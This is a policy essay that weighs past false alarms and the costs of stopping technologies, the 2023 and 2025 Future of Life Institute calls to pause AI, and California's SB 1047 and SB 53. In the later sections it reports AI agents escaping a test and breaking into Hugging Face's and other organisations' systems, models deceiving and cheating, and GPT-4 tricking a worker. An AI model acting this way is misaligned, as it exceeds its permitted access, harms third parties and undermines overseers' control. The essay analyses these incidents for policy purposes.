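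## How often early warnings proved right, and what stopping cost

Officials grounded the 737 MAX too late, while the danger that biologists feared in 1974 turned out not to be real. Knowing which mistake is more common would help people judge new warnings. This requires a base rate, the share of past warnings that proved right. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in health and environmental regulation.

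### Warnings that regulators ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of well-known hazards. The agency asked for each study to identify when scientists gave the first credible warning and what regulators then did. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. The first warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came in 1974. In all 14 cases, regulators failed to act on the early warnings.

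These histories show that people can ignore a good warning for decades, but not how often warnings are good, because the editors started with known hazards and looked back for the first warning. A search of the medical journals of 1898 would probably turn up plenty of alarms about harmless things, but people rarely write case studies about those. Most disasters can have had an early warning even if very few early warnings are followed by a disaster.

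### The 88 alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 report had asked industry representatives to suggest false alarms, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second report (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

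They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and if those were missing too, journal articles. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
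|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The most expensive of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six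 deaths. The flu never came back. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never discussed this openly, though a few members reportedly agreed during a break that distribution would take too long. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was reasonable given the evidence at the time. That may be true of March 1976, but small studies in human volunteers and monkeys soon suggested the virus was mild, which made storing the vaccine a better choice than it had first seemed.

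Only one of the four cases resembles a pause. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission to sell irradiated bacon, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at ordinary doses, and regulators allowed irradiated spices in 1983. In the other three cases, the government vaccinated people against swine flu, put a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage because regulators can catch them quickly. Regulators caught the swine flu mistake within a season, but took 15 years to begin correcting the irradiation mistake.

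### What the count leaves out

Four false alarms in 88 is not the rate for warnings in general, because the 88 cases are alarms that somebody had already disputed in print. Most of them came from a few books by critics of regulation. The sample leaves out warnings that everyone accepted, which makes the false share look too high. It also leaves out groundless warnings that people forgot before anybody wrote about them, which makes the share look too low. Nobody knows which omission is larger. The count is better evidence of how often critics are right when they call an alarm false.

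The definition also excludes much of what people usually call a false alarm. The scare over the MMR vaccine does not count because no government withdrew the vaccine, although frightened parents in Britain stopped vaccinating their children. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA would not count either, because scientists imposed it on themselves.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to how the reviewers decided that a risk was real. Cox was responding to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). According to Cox, the reviewers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measured value, and a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. Someone using those criteria could classify a nonexistent danger as real. In an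 article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance also calls the 67% threshold a subjective judgement and complains that the reviewers still listed genetically modified crops as undecided.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. Leaving aside the 13 cases about trade-offs and partial risks, four of the 32 alarms that the reviewers considered settled were false, or 13%. If the 11 alarms on which regulators never acted were all groundless, the share rises to 15 of 43, or 35%. If the 32 undecided alarms were groundless too, it rises to 47 of 75, or 63%. Both higher figures are upper limits, since some of those dangers may prove real. But a range of 13% to 63% is too wide to support the reviewers' conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

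### What closing nuclear plants cost

Hansen and Tickner did not count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because its critics had also worried about radioactive waste and cost. But stopping a technology can do more harm than good even when its danger is real. Economists have measured this in Japan and Germany, which closed nuclear plants after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its nuclear plants, power companies burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a natural experiment because it was caused by the accident rather than by any change in people's health. They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

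Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with an accident toll of about 1,360, made up of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, though nobody has yet attributed a death directly to radiation. If the effect they measured holds for the whole country, higher prices probably killed more people than that within four years. The main weakness of the estimate is that it relies on this extrapolation. The radiation figure is also disputed, and Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) defended their projection against the physicist Burton Richter in *Reply to the ‘Opinion on “Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi”’*, but this matters less because the evacuation accounts for nine tenths of the toll. The estimate also covers only deaths from cold. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019) reports that the economists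 thought the full harm, including dirtier air, was probably larger.

The fairer comparison is with the next accident, because closing the plants could not save anyone from one that had already happened. If the closure killed about 1,360 people every four years, and another accident would kill as many, the closure saved lives only if it prevented an accident like Fukushima every four years, or a much deadlier one less often. This is a stronger argument against a long closure than the study's, but it does not apply to a stop of a few months to inspect the reactors.

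Germany shut almost half its nuclear plants at once and planned to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures cost society about $12 billion a year. They used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how electricity production changed, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, local air pollution rose by about 12%, and the resulting 1,100 deaths a year accounted for $8.7 billion of the total. That is nearly $8 million per death, so most of the estimate depends on the value the economists assigned to a life.

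Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) and other commentary spread the 1,100 figure widely. But it comes from the working paper. In the final version, published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and even the top of that range is well below the working paper's cost estimate. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

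The losses in both countries were high because the plants were already supplying electricity and fossil fuels replaced much of it. Germany would have lost far fewer lives if it had closed its coal plants first.

### Hanson's argument that this time is never different

The economist Robin Hanson makes a much broader case against stopping in *This time is always different*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that nearly every big change in the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, and that its opponents, who had usually welcomed earlier changes, could describe a way for it to cause huge losses. He says that regions where opponents managed to block a change did badly on average. Hanson concludes that anyone who wants to block AI needs concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually harmful, not just that it is new in some way.

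People who want a pause say AI is different because it may be more intelligent than people, lie, or change society faster than anything before it. Hanson rejects some claimed differences, such as the idea that AI systems will merge into a single agent, and thinks the rest do not set AI apart from earlier big changes. He would use insurance against job losses and some legal liability instead of a pause. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said it is usually best to wait until problems show themselves, unless there is an argument for an exception.

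Hanson also objects that authorities that block a big change have typically blocked it indefinitely, and knows of none that waited until the change seemed good and then allowed it. Pauses in biology give this claim mixed support. Scientists restarted recombinant DNA work within seven months, but they had stopped only two types of experiment. The 2025 suspension of dangerous virus research led to a ban with no end date on part of the field.

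The main weakness of Hanson's argument is that it includes no count of blocked technologies. When a reader asked for an example, Hanson named nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that several countries run dozens of reactors, and Hanson replied that its potential was vastly larger. The Japanese and German studies support this example, but they cover two closures of one technology.

Another reader replied that the evidence comes from regional bans, where people can compare the region with places that carried on. A global pause would leave no such places, so nobody could see what people were losing. This makes a mistaken global pause harder to notice and correct, which supports Hanson's side. But the difference between regional and global bans also limits how far the regional record applies. If a technology can cause a worldwide disaster, a country that bans it alone still suffers the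 disaster, so it gains little from the ban and loses the technology's benefits. Regional bans on such technologies would look like mistakes even if a worldwide ban would have been wise.

### Why the record is biased

The invented research agency stopped work 49 times under its low bar. Because no one can observe a harm that was prevented, a critic could have called every stop a false alarm, and a supporter could have claimed that each one prevented a disaster.

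The benefits people give up by stopping are just as hard to see. The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. That applies to a factory that has to buy a filter, but much less to research, where the largest loss may be a discovery that nobody made. The nuclear studies are unusual because the plants already existed and economists knew how much power they produced.

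A comment on Hanson's post identifies another bias. Opponents often stop a change when they are right that it would be harmful. The changes that went ahead despite opposition are therefore likely to be better than the ones that were stopped, so their good record is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had blocked anything.

The record of past warnings is most biased for the worst harms, because only civilisations that survive can look back on it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation and other dangers would end civilisation, none of which has come true, but concedes that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face ten dangers, each with a 5% chance of destroying them. About 600 would survive all ten. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find ten failed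 predictions of doom, although the chance of destruction was about 40%. A record of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence that such dangers are small.

### What a decision about AI can borrow

Hansen and Tickner's table gives a rough starting point for ordinary, observable harms. They judged that 28 of the 88 disputed alarms, about one in three, concerned real risks. Even if Cox's objections ruled out half of those, about one in six would remain. A warning about AI therefore deserves investigation even when critics dismiss it as a scare.

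The break-even rule depends on the chance of a harm as large as the one people fear. The one-in-six figure doesn't estimate that chance, because many of the real risks in the table were modest, so it can't justify a pause by itself.

No comparable count exists for an AI system that escapes human control, and people disagree about which past events resemble it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses earlier technological revolutions as a guide and predicts that AI will transform society over decades. Someone who expects AI to act on goals of its own will find those revolutions a poor comparison. The choice of comparison settles most of the argument, so the resulting base rate adds little. Hanson is right to ask for concrete reasons, and a test in which a model does something dangerous is much better evidence than an average of past cases involving food additives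 and flu.

Evidence from other fields about the losses from stopping is easier to apply to AI. Withdrawing a model that many people rely on is like closing a working power station, because the loss starts at once and its size depends on what people use instead. Halting the training of a new model doesn't take away anything people already have, so the loss is smaller at first, but it grows with time and is harder to measure. The two pauses in research on pathogens and prions that began with an end date lasted more than four times as long as planned. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, but they are reason enough to check whether a six-month pause on AI would still be worthwhile if it lasted two years.

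## The 2023 call for a six-month pause on AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. No harm on the scale the institute feared had occurred. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory stopped training.

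### What the letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. It said the pause should include every major developer and be public, so that outsiders could verify it, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Under the proposal, existing models could stay in use and most AI research could continue.

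The institute feared that machines would flood the world with propaganda, take over all jobs, outsmart people and eventually control civilisation. It argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited mostly evidence of misuse. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. OpenAI had found that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block software. A news report described a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These cases showed that models could deceive and do harm, but none involved a model that had escaped its makers' control.

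During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would work on making existing models more accurate and easier to understand. Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

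The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the leading computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. It lists 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio would probably not have signed a year earlier but changed his mind because progress had sped up unexpectedly, according to Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*.

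### The case for stopping before anything happens

The main argument for a pause was that AI was improving faster than people could make it safe. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, gives a small example in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Aaronson did not sign the call for a pause, but a colleague did. The colleague and others had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, and those papers became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later. They were now writing about GPT-4 and expected that work to become obsolete too.

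Six months would have been enough time to finish roughly one round of papers. The underlying problem has lasted much longer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The institute's other main argument was that nobody could predict which dangerous abilities a larger model would have. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote a year later that companies considered a pause only once their experiments were "manifestly dangerous". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) compares waiting that long to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff.

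Aaronson was more willing to wait. He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. Waiting makes sense if the first disaster is limited enough to learn from, as in aviation. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he expected "a lot of lesser disasters" before any that threatened human extinction. That prediction supports waiting to some extent, but only if the smaller disasters have the same causes as the large one and people respond to them.

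Unpredictability is also a weaker argument for a halt than it seems. If people can learn what a larger model does only by training it, they will not find out during six months without training. They would learn more by increasing model size in small steps and testing each model.

Aaronson also asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio and the Internet. The best answer is that a loss of control over AI might be irreversible, whereas people could later correct much of the harm from propaganda or lost jobs. Under the break-even rule, the case for a pause therefore rests mostly on loss of control, which was the fear with the least evidence in 2023.

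### When would it have ended?

The institute asked for a pause of "at least" six months and set no end date. It also wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. It admitted that the government measures it wanted would take longer than six months, so at the end of September laboratories would probably have had to restart without most of the safeguards or extend the pause.

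Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anybody would know it was safe to resume. The letter contained no good answer. The biologists of 1974 had not set an end date either, but they had called a meeting for early the next year where they could decide when to resume.

### Enforcement and rivals

The institute suggested judging how powerful a model was by the amount of computation used to train it. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's technical details secret, so other companies couldn't be sure whether a planned model would use more computation than GPT-4 had. A regulator could have solved this by setting a specific computation limit.

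Checking compliance would have been easier. Tegmark pointed out that very few companies make the necessary chips and that the largest data centres are visible from space. But a limit on computation would become less effective as people learned to get more capability from less computation. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* noted that a model in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, could already run on a laptop.

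The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need every government and computer company to comply, and that nobody could force a powerful country to do so. This is a strong objection to a long, worldwide halt, but it is less persuasive against a six-month pause in 2023, when only a few companies could train anything more powerful than GPT-4.

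Those companies still had reasons to refuse. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling a pause "a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to warn about the technology, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the limit was set at the level of OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI would have to stop while its competitors, some of which employed signatories, could keep improving theirs.

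The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. That may be true of a distant rival, but a company nine months behind OpenAI could have kept training models up to GPT-4's level and ended the pause only three months behind. Tegmark also thought people exaggerated the problem of China, because its government had restricted its technology companies more than the United States had and would not want one of them to build something it couldn't control. This makes an agreement with China more plausible, but it would not reassure American companies that had stopped first.

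Competition may well have mattered more than disagreement about the danger. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

### A rush at the end, and distraction in the meantime

Critics also feared that companies would rush to train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. This would be a small problem if the pause ended on time, but a large one if it overran. If better chips and methods double what a given budget can achieve each year, companies could jump ahead by a factor of about 1.4 after six months, which is fairly modest, but by a factor of eight after three years.

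A six-month pause might also have changed very little. Companies can spend months preparing to train a large model, and the institute asked them to stop only the training. A company that used the pause to prepare might have lost hardly any time.

Other critics thought the discussion was a distraction. DAIR (2023), a research institute whose researchers had co-written a paper the letter cites, said the letter ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, in *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said the letter drew attention away from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. AI Snake Oil added that a pause on new models would do nothing about harm from existing ones.

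That last point is correct, but it shows only that a pause is not enough. The institute had also asked for liability rules and watermarks on AI-generated content, and DAIR supported watermarks too. It is harder to say whether fear of future AI took time away from present problems, since nobody seems to have measured it.

### What the signatories thought later

Few signatories expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, and almost none of the 37 who contributed had much hope that laboratories would stop for six months. Most did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The contributors signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take the risks more seriously. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but the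 letter's best-known supporters said similar things. Musk said he had not thought anyone would agree, and Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one.

By that standard, Tegmark considered the letter an overwhelming success. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Bengio welcomed the "groundswell of alarm", and Russell thought governments had finally begun to pay attention. The psychologist Gary Marcus was less satisfied. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, he gave the letter some credit for the attention to AI policy, but he told the institute that there had been a lot of talk but no new laws, and that no major company was willing to be open about its training data.

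Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it had given companies an excuse to be cautious and that he thought they had slowed down. Aguirre concluded a year later that they had, if anything, sped up. But he pointed to new rules, including the EU's AI Act and an order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

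The biologists of 1974 asked colleagues to join a halt that they would also follow. Most people who signed the 2023 letter had no control over the training they wanted to stop, and many were using the request to start a debate. This made the letter easier to sign, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for an actual pause.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter request, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

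The institute now lists 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, who had opposed the 2023 pause, among the leading names.

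The 2025 proposal replaces the date with conditions, which answers Aaronson's question about when work could resume. If nobody learned anything, companies could have restarted after six months under the 2023 proposal unless someone extended the pause, but they could never start under the 2025 one. Signatories disagree about whether the 2025 proposal is a ban. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Russell said it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

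The statement gives no method for measuring scientific consensus, though one could be devised. For example, a government might appoint 200 experts and require 180 to agree that a particular design was safe. But people who disagree about the danger would probably also disagree about whom to appoint. The experts would also need evidence about a system that nobody had built. They might get some from weaker models, but it is uncertain how well those results would apply to a far more capable system.

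Public support is easier to measure, through polls, elections or a referendum. Futurism reports that in the institute's own US poll, about 64% of people said nobody should build superintelligence until someone could prove it safe or controllable, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. But the statement does not specify what share of the public would count as strong support, or in which countries. A poll of Americans could hardly justify ending a worldwide prohibition. People's answers would also depend on what experts told them about safety, so the two conditions are not really independent.

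A company may also not know that a model is superintelligent until it has trained it. To prevent companies from training such a model, a government would have to ban something it could measure earlier, such as training runs above a certain size, and would again need to choose a threshold.

### The warnings of 2023 against the record

The institute phrased most of its fears as questions and gave no dates, so it is hard to judge whether they came true. Some of its critics made clearer predictions.

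| Warning or prediction in 2023 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot reliably control their models (the institute) | Largely right: some models have deceived people, cheated and acted outside their tests |
| People may lose control of civilisation (the institute) | Has not happened |
| Machines may take over all jobs (the institute) | Has not happened: US unemployment was 4.3% in mid-2026 |
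| Machines may flood the world with propaganda (the institute) | Hard to judge, because the institute did not define a flood |
| New risks will come mainly from connecting models to other software (AI Snake Oil) | Largely right: agents that use such connections have caused real incidents |
| Exam results reveal little about how useful a model is (AI Snake Oil) | Too dismissive, at least for programming |

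The warning about control has held up best, given the early signs of deception and cheating that Bengio described to Transformer in 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The institute had feared this sort of behaviour, though on a far larger scale.

The Internet Governance Project uses the unemployment figure to argue that the alarm about jobs was excessive. The figure does rule out mass unemployment so far, but hiring could have fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI without changing it much. The group also notes that humans are still around, which is weak evidence about the danger because nobody would be left to observe human extinction.

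AI Snake Oil was right that connecting models to email, websites and other software would create new dangers. But it accused the institute of exaggerating what AI could do. By July 2026, AI was doing most of the coding at technology companies under human supervision, according to 444's *Kutatók kérik, hogy lassítsák a mesterséges intelligencia fejlesztését, mielőtt baj lesz* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Tegmark had cited a forecast that AI would match people's general abilities in 2026. People still disagree about whether it has, but the forecast was much closer to right than the decades he said most experts had expected three years earlier.

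### What six months could have taught

A pause in 2023 would not necessarily have reduced the danger, even if the warnings about it were right. Researchers would have spent the six months studying GPT-4 and weaker models. They could have examined how GPT-4 deceived the worker and developed better tests, but most of the behaviour that Bengio described appeared in models that companies trained after the pause would have ended.

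Under the break-even rule, the less risk a pause removes, the higher the chance of harm must be to justify it. In the earlier example of harm that is hard to repair, a six-month pause that removed 30% of the risk was worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeded 2.2%. If studying GPT-4 removed only 5% of the risk, the chance would have to exceed 13%, and if it removed only 1%, 67%.

Researchers could learn more from a later pause, because they would have models closer to the dangerous ones. But people might not recognise the right moment, and companies would be under greater pressure to continue. The most useful work during a 2023 pause would therefore have been agreeing on which test results should trigger the next pause and who could enforce it. OpenAI and other companies later wrote their own thresholds without pausing, so a pause was not essential for that. But six months might have produced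 shared thresholds with outside auditors, as the institute wanted, instead of separate promises that each company could revise.

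## California's choice between duties before harm and reports after it

The 2023 open letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not agree to one. No government did, but California's legislature later passed two bills on frontier models, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have made developers prepare for a catastrophe before they trained a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents. In most cases, a report is due only after someone has been hurt.

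### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have set conditions for training large AI models, but it did not order a pause. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely, according to a passage of the bill in Digital Trends. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that developers would also have had to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and undergo an outside audit every year. Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

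The shutdown requirement would have kept a later pause possible. Building a shutdown system delays research very little, so under the break-even rule even a small chance of needing one would justify building it. The risk assessments are harder to judge, because their value depends on how well anyone can assess a model that does not exist yet.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said might give people a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large model even for basic tasks.

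His other main objection was to accepting a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, by which he presumably meant measurements of how their abilities and dangers were developing. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had just signed, which dealt with specific, known risks.

Newsom did not say what such an analysis would have to show before he would sign a stronger bill. A pause has the same fault if it doesn't specify when research can restart. Eight members of Congress from California had similarly complained to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". That was largely accurate in 2024, but it is true of any danger that people try to prevent before it first occurs.

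Newsom's point about smaller models was reasonable, but SB 53 also selects models by size. He may have found a crude threshold more acceptable when it triggered lighter duties. His point about use looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule based on how customers use a model would not have applied to that test.

### What SB 53 requires

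AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They must review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

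These duties apply before harm occurs, so SB 53 is only partly a system of review. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer still decides what to promise, and the law does not require it to include a threshold at which it would stop work.

The incident rules depend much more on harm. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident".

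| What happens | What else must be true before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters) | It results in death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | It causes harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

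A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An ordinary report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

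The rule on stolen weights shows the problem with waiting for harm. Suppose a thief copies a model that can help people make a biological weapon, and the developer notices the same day. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not yet reportable under the first category. If someone later uses the copy in a deadly attack, the developer must report the theft, but nobody can recall the copy or undo the deaths. The information would have been most useful to officials before the attack, when the law did not require the developer to provide it.

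### Reports and enforcement so far

The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries of them until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

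The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

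Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the unauthorised access to other organisations' systems that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already identified the problem in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which compared the Hugging Face incident with the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Three required harm that had not happened. The fourth concerned deception by a model, and it was uncertain whether the incident met any of its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to solve their task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it was arguably not designed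 to provoke deception. It was also hard to show that an incident with no injuries and little financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their laws had the same gap.

California then turned to laws that do not depend on whether an incident was reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI and subpoenaed it as part of a wider inquiry, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices. He claimed the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).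 OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Unlike a short incident report, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence. But it begins after the damage, takes a long time, and gives the company a reason to be careful about what it admits, which is why aviation investigators leave blame to the courts.

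#### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

The shutdown requirement alone would probably have achieved little, because a company can't shut down its models in time if it doesn't know they are misbehaving. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An outside auditor might have noticed poor monitoring beforehand, but only if the audit had covered that test environment.

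OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants stricter rules on monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the company's proposal to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security. Such monitoring would be more useful than a shutdown system alone.

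### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), treated more than observed harm as evidence, drawing on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations. Standards of evidence also vary between policy fields. Health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. If lawmakers accept only observed harm as evidence about loss of control, they are in effect waiting for an accident before they act.

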